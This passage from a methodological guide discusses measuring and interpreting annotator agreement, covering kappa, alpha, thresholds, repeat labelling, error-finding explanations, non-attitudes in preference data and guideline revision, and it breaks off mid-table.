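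Gwet argues convincingly that kappa depends on how common each label is, as well as on the annotators' skill. Two annotators who each correctly label about 90% of hateful posts and about 90% of the rest, and who make their mistakes independently, will agree on 82% of posts from any forum. By Gwet's equations, their kappa is 0.64 if half the posts are hateful but 0.12 if 2% are. The annotators are equally skilled in both cases, so it would be unfair to compare their kappa with another team's if the two teams labelled different material.

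Artstein and Poesio reply that the low score is justified, because reliability means being able to tell the labels apart. If 20 of 1,000 posts are hateful, each of the same two annotators will correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so about five out of six posts they flag are harmless. The low kappa reflects how little use their "hateful" labels are on this forum, even though the annotators are no worse at the job than before.

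AC1 can fail to reveal this problem. Suppose the second annotator on the gardening forum stops reading and marks all 100 posts "not hateful". Agreement with the first annotator, who still flags 12, rises to 88%. Kappa falls to 0, while AC1 rises to 0.86. Someone who always clicks the same button isn't guessing the way Gwet's formula assumes. Even in Gwet's own example, the raters never agreed that a person lacked the trait.

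So for a project that needs to find something rare, the low kappa is a correct warning. The dispute continues, and *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports growing complaints since 2013 about the odd results of both kappa and alpha. The forum company can avoid much of this problem by reporting agreement on each label separately. It could tell readers most of what matters by reporting that each annotator flagged 12 posts and that both flagged 2 of the 22 posts flagged in total.

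### Where the thresholds come from

Landis and Koch published the best-known scale in 1977. They called a kappa below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". They offered these bands as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists rated how certain a multiple sclerosis diagnosis was for each patient, and admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Other writers use different labels. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* lists the bands alongside a version by Altman, who called 0.61 to 0.80 "good" and used "poor" for 0 to 0.20.

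Computational linguists mostly use a stricter rule, under which 0.80 is good and 0.67 to 0.80 allows tentative conclusions. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 to a 1980 comment by Krippendorff about content analysis. He had noticed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. Training a model is a different use of data from looking for such correlations. Carletta's 1996 paper carried the rule over to computational linguistics and to kappa.

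In a 2004 passage quoted by Statistics How To, Krippendorff called 0.667 "the lowest conceivable limit" even for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio report that by then he also considered 0.80 a fairly low standard. In their own projects, only scores above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality. But they doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose, and they note that researchers have built useful datasets with scores of about 0.7.

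A kappa of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on one scale and below the minimum on the other. Neither rating is based on a calculation of the harm mistakes would cause. A company that will remove posts automatically should require higher agreement than one that only wants to decide which posts a moderator sees first.

### Random and systematic disagreement

Reidsma and Carletta tested whether the 0.80 rule protects people who train models. They simulated the data because nobody knows the true label of every item in a real dataset. They generated 3,000 items, each with a known label from a set of five, then made 200 versions with labels corrupted to imitate annotators' mistakes. The versions had kappas from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones.

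When the mistakes were random, the network performed well even at low kappas. The mistakes had no pattern to learn, so the network learned the real relationship. It scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, since some of its apparent errors were correct answers on items the "annotator" had mislabeled. A developer who had only the corrupted labels to test against would have underestimated the model.

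The results were very different when the simulated annotator overused one label. The network learned to overuse it too, and because the test labels had the same bias, its measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy. The kappa values at which this happened depended on how strongly the items' features predicted their labels. With a very strong relationship, it happened only below about 0.55. With a moderate or strong one, it happened at values that researchers commonly tolerate, and with a weak one it could happen even above 0.8.

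This is a realistic danger for the forum company. If one annotator tends to flag any post that mentions immigration, a model can learn to do the same, and its mistakes will be scored as correct when it is tested on that annotator's labels. Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two annotators disagreed and checking whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreement has a pattern, but a pattern may also exist that the check is too weak to find.

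The simulation used a single feature and two simple kinds of mistake, so its exact turning points won't carry over to other projects. The general result should, because any learning method picks up patterns in its training labels. Artstein and Poesio accept this result but say that agreement studies have another purpose. Somebody still has to check whether the labels correspond to anything real, because a model may learn them well even if they don't.

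### When a high score misleads

Agreement is evidence of *reliability*, which means that other annotators who followed the same guidelines would produce much the same labels. *Validity* means that the labels capture what they are supposed to. If annotators can't apply a rule consistently, their labels can't all be valid applications of it, but consistent labels can still be wrong. People often confuse reliability with validity. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) cite an annotation manual that wrongly says kappa serves to "assess labelling accuracy".

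A shared bias can produce a high agreement score, as with the ten annotators from one political camp. Adding more annotators will help only if some of them are likely to judge the items differently.

Easy items also raise the score. If 100 obvious posts, half of them plainly hateful and half plainly harmless, are added to the 100 political posts with a kappa of 0.60, and the annotators agree on all the new ones, agreement rises to 90% and kappa to 0.80. The project now reaches the usual threshold, although its annotators are no better at the difficult posts. Broader labels can have a similar effect. Artstein and Poesio describe a study of word meanings in which grouping fine distinctions together raised the score from about 0.45 to 0.86. That may be a good decision if nobody needs the finer distinctions, but the higher score measures agreement on a different, easier task.

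The formulas also assume that annotators work separately. If they discuss a post before labelling it, their agreement partly reflects who was most persuasive. Experts who have worked together for years may also agree because of a shared understanding that the guidelines never mention, in which case outsiders who had only the guidelines would label differently. Discussion is useful for fixing labels, but the company should calculate its score from the labels people gave before they talked.

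Annotators who make the same mistakes can agree on wrong labels, and copies of one language model are the extreme case. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, three copies will agree perfectly, however bad the labels are, and the project will have paid for three labels per item from what is effectively one annotator. If the answers vary between runs, the score measures the model's self-consistency, and a model can be consistently mistaken. Using models from different developers is better, though they may have learned some of the same mistakes from similar data. The project still needs to compare the models' labels with people's.

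### When a low score is acceptable

In a survey of opinions, a low agreement score may not be a fault. The group that gave personal views in Röttger and colleagues' experiment had a kappa of only 0.20, which is not evidence that they did the job badly.

A low agreement score doesn't prove that annotators did their work well or badly. Suppose ten people rate puns and slapstick jokes as funny or not. Five laugh only at the puns and five only at the slapstick, so every joke splits them five to five. Fleiss' kappa is −0.11, slightly below the 0 expected if they had all tossed coins, even though each person's taste is consistent. Kappa alone can't distinguish this group from one that clicked at random, but showing people some of the jokes again would reveal whether they repeat their ratings.

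A survey can also produce a dependable result from people who disagree. If 60 out of 100 viewers find a joke funny, two viewers picked at random will agree about it only slightly more than half the time. But another 100 viewers from the same audience would probably give a figure within 10 or 15 points of the first. Hayes and Krippendorff reject Cronbach's alpha (a different measure from Krippendorff's alpha) as a measure of agreement, but consider it appropriate for the reliability of an average score. A streaming service that wants average ratings should check whether the averages are stable, and should also look at the individual ratings. The pun and slapstick fans together would average 50% on every joke, which would hide the difference between the two groups.

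### What to report

A score from a sample of items is an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval. For the political forum's kappa of 0.60, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76, which spans "moderate" and "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. For the gardening forum, it runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.3. A kappa significantly above 0 doesn't show that annotators are reliable, because they may agree only a little more than they would by chance.

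Hayes and Krippendorff obtained their intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many random samples from the existing data and recalculating the score for each one. With 10,000 samples, the interval for their newspaper ratings was 0.71 to 0.81. They also calculated the probability that the true alpha was below a chosen minimum, which was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80. These probabilities are more useful to a manager than the score of 0.76 alone.

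Rare labels require larger samples. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of a software manual, gives a minimum of 139 labelled items for two annotators and four equally common labels, if the aim is to establish an alpha of at least 0.80 at the 5% significance level. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is that the sample should be large enough for each label to produce five agreements by chance. The gardening forum's annotators would produce 1.44 chance agreements on "hateful" per 100 posts, so the company would need about 350 posts to reach five.

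An overall score can hide large differences, so the company should also publish the agreement on each label and a table showing how often annotators chose each combination of labels. In one study of word meanings that Artstein and Poesio cite, scores for individual words ranged from 0.007 to 0.92. It also helps to keep the agreement on each item. With two annotators this is always 0 or 1, but with ten it distinguishes a post that split them seven to three from one on which nine agreed, so the manager can decide which posts to look at first.

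Readers also need to know which measure the company used and, if it was alpha, which distances it used. "Kappa" alone is ambiguous, because many papers use the word for Fleiss' version and others for Cohen's. The company should also state how many annotators labelled each item, how it chose the annotators and the items, whether the annotators worked separately, and whether they relied on anything besides the written guidelines.

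## Separating mistakes and unstable answers from real differences

The forum company knows that its annotators split seven to three over "Send the whole lot of them home", and it can calculate how often they split over other posts. But it can't tell from these figures why they disagreed. To find out, it needs more than one label from each person for each post, and the cheapest extra information to collect is a second label from the same person on the same post.

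### Showing annotators the same items again

Suppose the company shows the post to the same annotators two weeks later, and the vote is again seven to three. Two different kinds of group could produce this result.

In one group, everybody has a settled view. The same seven of ten annotators say "hateful" both times, so each person matches their own earlier label 100% of the time. Two people drawn at random from a large pool with the same split would match each other only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

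In the other group, nobody has a settled view, and each person has a 70% chance of saying "hateful" each time they label the item. Two different people still match 58% of the time, but that is also how often one person gives the same answer twice. On average, about one of the three original dissenters would dissent again. If annotators repeat their own labels only as often as they match each other, there is no evidence of stable differences between them. The disagreements in this group are noise, so a company that kept the labels would not be preserving different perspectives.

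Most groups fall somewhere in between, so it helps to compare the rate at which different people disagree on a post to the rate at which the same person changes their answer when labeling it again. Suppose different people disagree on 30% of posts. If people also change their own answers on 29%, almost all the disagreement between them comes from unstable answers. If they change their answers on only 5%, most of the disagreement reflects stable differences. With two labels, the gap between the two rates is twice the variance, across annotators, in the probability of choosing "hateful" for a given post, so it is zero only when everyone has the same probability. This assumes that people don't remember their first answer, since memory makes them look more consistent than they are.

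*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on four tasks. Crowdworkers in the United States judged whether posts were offensive, whether texts were positive, negative or objective, whether one statement followed from another (entailment), and whether an expression referred to anything (anaphora). In "it is raining", for example, "it" refers to nothing. Each task had 50 items on which earlier annotators had often disagreed. Sixteen people labelled everything twice, two weeks apart.

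| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement with oneself | Self-disagreement as a share of disagreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Overall, people disagreed with themselves about three quarters as often as they disagreed with each other, so about a quarter of the disagreement between people is evidence of stable differences. That share was largest for entailment, which depends on logic and word meaning. It was smaller for offensive language, although one might expect people's values to divide them more there.

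The items were unusually hard, so an ordinary sample would produce higher agreement of both kinds. Some of the inconsistency may also have come from inattention. But a few careless workers can't account for it, because every annotator's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%.

Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped to classify single items this way. They would count an item as subjective if annotators disagreed with each other but kept to their own answers, and as ambiguous or difficult if annotators also changed their own answers. Two researchers then judged for themselves whether items were subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They agreed poorly with each other (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task), and their judgments were not significantly related to the agreement scores. The judgments may be as much at fault as the scheme, but for now it is safer to use the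 test to describe a whole dataset than to sort individual items.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of model responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Yet when annotators rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. They seem to have had different but fairly stable ideas of when two texts mean the same thing. However, one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, and a fair comparison would count how often different annotators' ratings were also within one point of each other.

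Preferences between chatbot answers can be much less stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. When their first preference had been slight, they preferred the same answer in only 17 of 29 cases. The researchers therefore tested their models only on strong preferences. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer adds almost no work, and here it would have identified many of the unstable labels in advance.

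Few projects run repeat tests. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported one, over half of them about machine translation. Harvey and colleagues interviewed annotation managers, and one called the test "low-hanging fruit", but very few of the others had used it.

Repeating items to check each annotator's consistency isn't expensive. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's preferences.) By their calculation, a project that pays $5,000 for 10,000 labels would pay $250 more for 500 repeats. Longer gaps are better, because two earlier studies cited by Abercrombie and colleagues found that consistency fell as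 the interval grew.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that is only enough to identify people who answer almost at random. If someone's true self-agreement is 75%, a test with 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 19 points. Pooling all 500 repeats reduces the margin to about 4 points, so the company can trust the overall figure much more than any individual's.

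A low score alone isn't enough to tell why an annotator's labels changed. An annotator with a firm view who clicks the wrong button 10% of the time will match their earlier labels only 82% of the time, and someone who is slightly undecided can get a similar score. Another of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that annotators' understanding of a concept changes as they work, so a changed label may be an improvement. A high score doesn't rule out mistakes, because an annotator who has misread a rule will probably misread it again in two weeks.

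### Asking for reasons

To tell a misreading from a real difference, the company has to find out what annotators were thinking. In Sandri and colleagues' study, a linguist guessed at the annotators' reasons, while Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked annotators to give their own reasons and then judge those reasons.

The VariErr dataset was built from 500 items of *natural language inference*, a task in which annotators read a premise and decide whether it makes a second statement true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the study's first author. In the first round, they could give an item more than one label but had to explain each in a sentence. This produced 1,933 labels with explanations.

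At least a month later, each annotator saw the anonymized labels and explanations for every item, including their own. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. Unlike in adjudication, they could accept several labels for one item. A label counted as an error only if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

In one item, the premise was that some people made little effort to convert local inhabitants despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, and the second statement was that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose "contradiction", but one also chose "entailment", with the explanation "the speaker does not understand". Neither text has a speaker, so the explanation may have been meant for another item. In the second round, all four annotators rejected the explanation, including the one who wrote it.

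After merging identical labels for the same item, the researchers had 878 labels, of which 129 (14.7%) were errors. Only 23 of 403 neutral labels were errors, compared with 53 of 263 entailments and 53 of 212 contradictions. When the researchers kept only the labels that annotators stood by, alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. The items still had an average of 1.50 valid labels each, down from 1.76. Mistakes therefore explained part of the disagreement, but much of it remained. The exact figures won't carry over to other projects, because the items came from a collection of cases on which annotators had already disagreed.

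The result also depends on whose judgment decides whether a label is an error. One premise suggested that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for preprints, and the second statement was that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator chose "contradiction" and later rejected their own explanation for it, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. Under the rule, that rejection makes the label an error. But the annotator had by then read two explanations for "neutral", which pointed out that the premise gives no maximum price. The annotator may have noticed a mistake or been persuaded by a good argument.

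The opposite problem occurs when an annotator defends a mistake. Annotators stood by 92 explanations for "neutral" that their peers rejected. If each label had required an explanation accepted by at least two of the other three annotators, 236 of the 878 labels (27%) would have failed, nearly twice as many as when annotators judged their own explanations. That rule would catch more of the misreadings that annotators defend, but it would also let a majority reject a sound minority view, which the method was designed to prevent. For a survey of opinions, annotators' judgments of their own explanations are the better test. When annotators are applying a company's policy, the company should decide which explanations fit it.

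Explanations take time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which comes to nearly 20 minutes of work per item. The forum company could save most of this time by asking for reasons only on posts where its annotators disagree, but it would then miss any mistakes they all made. Zuo, Plank and Peng object in *EVADE* that two human rounds are costly and may still miss plausible labels, and they propose using language models to generate and check the explanations.

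Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the errors without a second round. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious, and the researchers counted how many of the top 100 were real errors. A random ranking would place about 15 errors in the top 100.

| Method | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Labels to which a small model, trained on the data, gave a low probability | 24 |
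| Labels that few of 100 crowdworkers had chosen | 35 |
| Labels that few of the four annotators had chosen | 42 |
| GPT-4's judgement of the explanations | 46 |
| The other annotators' judgements of the explanations | 47 |

GPT-4, released in 2023, nearly matched the human judges in this top 100 but did clearly worse over the full ranking. Today's models are much stronger and may do better. The small model did badly alone, but using it to order labels with the same number of votes gave the best overall ranking.

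Still, more than half of the labels that GPT-4 ranked as most suspicious were valid, and nearly all of these came from items with more than one valid label. A company that automatically deleted suspicious labels would mostly delete legitimate minority answers. It would do better to use the ranking to decide which labels people should check first.

### Splitting the variation into its sources

Explanations deal with one label at a time. A statistical model can instead estimate how much each source of disagreement contributes across a whole dataset. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow the idea from psychology and survey research, where people have long treated an answer as a true value plus several kinds of error. They write the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

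Y_ijt ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μ_j | Shared truth: how annotators in general interpret the item | People mostly read the post as hateful |
| δ_ij | Personal interpretation: a stable difference in how one annotator sees it | Tom regards calls for deportation as harsh politics |
| β_j | Item difficulty: whatever makes the item hard for everyone | The rest of the thread is missing |
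| ρ_i | Annotator tendency: a habit that carries over from item to item | Maria flags more posts of every kind |
| σ_ijt | Momentary noise | Tom is tired and clicks the wrong button |

The function f turns these influences into a choice between labels, but it doesn't simply add them up to a percentage. Maria's strictness may change her label for a borderline post but will make almost no difference for one that is obviously hateful or harmless.

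A project can't estimate all five from ordinary labels. If Tom labels the post once and disagrees with everyone, his label could reflect either his interpretation or a slip. A project needs repeats to separate δ from σ. Without them, it can still estimate how much of the variation is between items and how much is between annotators. Those estimates are also a starting point for the models of annotator accuracy that some developers use to combine labels.

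Chew and colleagues propose using judgements like those in VariErr's second round to diagnose whether a task has one truth or several. The chance that a judge accepts someone's label depends on an overall average plus the effects of the person who gave the label, the judge, the item, and the pair of people. If the variance mostly comes from the items, some items are confusing but everyone responds to them in much the same way, which suggests one truth. If it mostly comes from annotators and pairs of annotators, that suggests several truths. Pairs matter because two people who keep accepting each other's reasoning and rejecting other people's probably share an interpretation.

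Finding that labels vary mostly between items doesn't prove that the question has a factual answer. If ten people all laugh at one joke and none laugh at another, the variance is between the jokes, even though humor is a matter of taste.

When Chew and colleagues applied the diagnostic to VariErr, the variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers. They conclude that the task fits the several-truths view better, but their numbers don't support this very well. In the ideal several-truths pattern, as they define it, the variances for labellers and pairs are both much larger than the variance for items. Here the two add up to only about a quarter of the item variance.

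The largest variance is for judges and measures how much they differ in their readiness to accept explanations. Under the model, a typical judge accepts a typical label about 90% of the time, a judge one standard deviation stricter accepts it about 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient about 97%. Judges can differ this much in strictness and still agree on which explanations are better.

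The study also had only four judges. By the usual formula for a variance estimated from four values, the true variance could be less than half the estimate or more than ten times it. The study can show that these four people differed, but it provides little evidence about annotators in general.

Chew and colleagues report two other analyses, both with problems. In the first, they treated the label with the most support in the second round as correct and counted any other label as an error. The odds of an error were nine times higher on "ambiguous" items, which they defined as items for which annotators had accepted more than one label. On such an item, choosing any accepted label other than the most supported one counts as an error, so these definitions produce much of the ninefold difference. Measures taken from the text alone, such as sentence length and shared words, predicted almost nothing.

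That analysis also included a term for momentary noise, but no annotator had labelled the same item twice. The two "trials" were two ways of scoring the same label, with and without its explanation. The second counted a label as correct if it differed from the consensus and its explanation made no sense. The estimate therefore doesn't measure the effects of tiredness or distraction.

The other analysis counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected the explanation for it. Error rates differed widely between annotators but hardly at all between items. Most of the difference between annotators probably reflects how strictly they judge rather than personal truths. Annotators judged their own labels, so a stricter judge would appear to make more errors. The diagnostic, which separates labelling from judging, showed almost no difference between people as labellers and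 a large one between them as judges. Annotators also rejected their own labels less often on ambiguous items, but an item counted as ambiguous only if annotators had accepted at least two labels for it.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, by Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), gives better evidence that the four VariErr annotators had stable habits. They trained a classifier to guess which annotator had written a label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time from one example, compared with 25% by chance, and 96% of the time from groups of 50. Some of that signal is in the labels, since one annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others. But some of it may be writing style, such as a preference for long sentences, which doesn't show that the annotators judged the logic differently. The result also suggests that removing names in VariErr's second round gave only weak anonymity.

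The approach is still worth using with better data. Chew and colleagues recommend more annotators, real repeat labeling over time, and designs in which the same people label the same items. They also warn that two annotators may agree regularly because they share a shortcut or had the same training, so a strong effect for pairs wouldn't prove that there are several truths.

### Checking for answers with no opinion behind them

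All of these methods can treat an answer as a view when the annotator has no view on the question. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same policy question at different times gave nearly unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference data for AI systems contains many of these, and that developers should look for them before deciding how to combine people's preferences. They distinguish four types of response:

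| Type | What happened | An example of one person's ratings, out of 100 | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no preference but had to answer | A chatbot's reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person made up their mind on the spot, using whatever stood out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask the question better and interpret the answer cautiously |
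| Measurement artifact | The person misunderstood or didn't read | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person had a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | A reply that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

They propose four checks. *Temporal consistency* is whether a person rates the same item the same way later. *Framing consistency* is whether a person gives the same rating when a request is worded differently. *Order consistency* is whether a person makes the same choice when the two answers swap places. *Cross-item consistency* is whether a person takes similar positions on items that involve the same value. None of these checks can detect an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". They estimate that adding reworded items to the repeated ones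 raises the cost of annotation by 15% to 25%, and that a full study with interviews raises it by 50% or more.

The examples in the table come from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These figures can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also classified the cases largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They labeled all 18 exchanges of greetings and thanks as non-attitudes, but some of those ratings may have been slips with the rating scale.

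To study the effect of framing, the researchers used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 according to their own values. The researchers considered three pairs of these prompts to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the other version. However, only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the second version of the reactor prompt asked how to "maximize reactor power output", which a layperson might take for an engineering question.

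They report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. If these findings are right, a routine quality filter could change which requests a chatbot refuses.

The 18.6% figure is less reliable than it looks. It appears to be the sum of two results: 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) flipped when the researchers kept only the more consistent half of the annotators, and another 11 flipped when they kept only the less consistent half. Removing half the annotators at random might also have flipped some verdicts, since the researchers took the majority among samples of only five annotators and Li and colleagues had deliberately filled the dataset with borderline prompts. Supporting the claim would require a comparison with random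 removal.

The bigger problem is how inconsistency was measured. Nobody in PluriHarms rated a prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead grouped prompts by theme and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, relative to random groups of that person's ratings. Suppose Ana gives 10 to a homeowner's question about how burglars get in and 90 to a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's house, while Ben gives them 85 and 90. Ana will tend to score as less consistent, though she may have read the prompts more closely. People who judge by topic tend to score as more consistent, and Li and colleagues had chosen prompts that ranged from harmless to harmful, so the filter may have removed many of the annotators who distinguished between the two.

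Even a filter based on true repeats could remove the wrong people. Someone who sees merit in both answers, or who is still forming a view, will sometimes change their choice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who prefers answer A 75% of the time has a real but weak preference. That person repeats their choice only 62.5% of the time, while someone who chooses at random repeats it 50% of the time. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 120 repeated comparisons per person, far more than the 20 or so that a normal project could collect. A strict cutoff would therefore exclude many people with mixed feelings along with those who have no preference, and the remaining data would make opinions look firmer than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

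A project can offer an "unsure" option without penalizing people for using it, leave greetings and other trivial exchanges out of preference data, and give unstable answers less weight instead of deleting them. If the forum company surveys its users before writing its policy, it should want to know if a third of them have no settled view of the post.

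## Using disagreement to repair the guidelines

Once the forum company has corrected slips and set aside unstable answers, careful annotators will still disagree about some posts because they read a rule differently. If the company wants annotators to apply one policy consistently, it can use each of these disagreements to find a sentence in the guidelines that needs work.

### The working loop

Projects usually repair their guidelines before the main labelling starts, by repeating a short cycle:

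1. Several annotators label a small batch of items independently.
2. The manager measures their agreement and lists the items that split them.
3. The manager groups those items by the rule in dispute.
4. The manager revises each disputed rule or adds an example to it.
5. Annotators label fresh items under the revised guidelines. If they still split in a pattern, the cycle starts again.

The batches can be small. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of terms from research on prion diseases, began with 20 abstracts, and *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a pilot of about 50 items. The two PrionNER annotators later labelled 70 abstracts separately and measured their agreement before discussing any of them. They then applied their decisions to the abstracts they had labelled earlier. Teams often forget this last step, so their early and late labels follow different versions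 of the rules.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends logging each round's date, version and agreement score to help tell real improvement from random variation. The log is useful, but scores from small batches are noisy. With 100 posts, the political forum's kappa of 0.60 had a margin of error of about 0.16 either way, so a rise to 0.70 in the next batch of 100 would be weak evidence of improvement.

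### A rule against offensive language

Suppose the forum company adds the rule "Remove posts that contain offensive language." Five annotators label 100 posts and split on 22. The manager reads those 22 posts and notes, for each one, the question that seems to have divided the annotators.

| Question in dispute | Posts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Does quoting offensive language count? | 9 | Revise the rule |
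| Does swearing at nobody in particular count? | 6 | Revise the rule |
| Who is the post about? | 4 | Show the rest of the thread |
| None (somebody misclicked or skimmed) | 3 | Correct the labels |

The nine posts with quotations include a complaint from a woman whose neighbour shouted a slur at her and a teacher's question about a word in a novel. Some annotators checked whether a post contained an offensive word, while others considered whether the writer was using it to offend, and the rule allows both readings.

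Exempting complaints about neighbours wouldn't help with the novel. In *DiZiNER* (2026), one language model rewrites the instructions for several others. It looks for recurring patterns in their disagreements and favours general principles drawn from those patterns over fixes for single cases. The same approach works for people. The company might write that offensive language breaks the rule when the writer uses it, but not when the writer quotes it to report, discuss or criticize it. It could then add two examples: the complaint about the neighbour stays up, and a post that approvingly repeats a slur as something "my grandad always said" comes down.

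The manager can't test the new rule on the same nine posts, because the rule was written to fit them and the annotators may remember the discussion. Another 100 random posts would contain only about nine quotations, so it makes sense to search for 40 new posts that quote somebody. Agreement on these 40 won't be comparable with agreement in the pilot, since the manager chose them for their difficulty.

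For a better comparison, the company could recruit ten new annotators, randomly assign five to the old rule and five to the new one, and have everyone label the same 40 posts. If the old-rule group disagrees on 18 posts and the new-rule group on 7, the new wording probably reduced the disagreement.

### Why new annotators matter

Without new annotators, the company can't easily tell whether its guidelines improved or its annotators got used to each other. After three meetings, Tom knows that Maria doesn't flag sarcasm, and he stops flagging it too. Their agreement rises although nobody has added anything about sarcasm to the guidelines.

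Many projects can't tell whether agreement rose because the guidelines improved or because the annotators grew more familiar with the task. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) has the same experts label again after each revision, and suggests that two rounds are usually enough. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators with teaching experience labelled three batches, discussing their disagreements and updating the guidelines after each. Every measure of agreement improved from batch to batch. The researchers took this as a sign that human annotators can apply their scheme effectively, but it shows only that these two could. The better evidence for the rules is that agreement improved most in the part of the task whose instructions the annotators had largely rewritten, because growing familiarity should have helped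 with every part.

Managers often test new annotators on items that already have gold labels. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) notes that if newcomers do badly, the project can retrain them or, preferably, refine the guidelines. A newcomer who misses many different items may need training, but if most newcomers miss the same item, the problem is more likely to be the rule. The study applies the same cycle to language models, treating each revision of the guidelines as a way of training a new annotator.

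*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) gives an unusually full account of repeated rounds of labelling and discussion. An enthymeme is an argument with a missing part. For example, a tweet might argue that a vaccine isn't a proper vaccine because someone who received it fell ill, leaving out the premise that proper vaccines always prevent illness. Three annotators labelled four sets of about 40 tweets each and met after every set.

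The annotators' alpha for whether a tweet left something out was 0.018 on the first set, little better than chance. For the second set, they had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion, and agreement improved. Before the third set, the researchers defined which claims about immigration and COVID-19 counted as controversial, and alpha reached 0.454. It fell to 0.310 on the fourth set.

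Pastor and Oostdijk blame the fall on one annotator, who produced streaks of poor work, especially towards the end of sets. That annotator may well have deserved to be removed, but probably didn't cause the fall. On the fourth set, the same annotator and one colleague agreed with a kappa of 0.746. For the three-way score to be as low as 0.310, the third annotator must have agreed very little with either of them. With 40 tweets in a set, chance alone could account for much of the fall.

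The researchers then tried the guidelines on new annotators and chose the best annotators for the main project. Alpha for the finished dataset of 1,482 tweets was 0.516. Choosing the best annotators will have helped, as did having them label a shared practice set and discuss it, but the guidelines clearly worked for people who hadn't helped to develop them. Pastor and Oostdijk never wanted complete agreement. They limited the subject matter so that the remaining differences would be about how people interpreted the arguments. The loop is therefore useful even to researchers who intend to keep the disagreements in their data.

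### Three causes and their remedies

Revising a rule helps only if the rule caused the disagreement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement among annotators judging whether a chatbot's output is safe. The quotation problem is one of their examples.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
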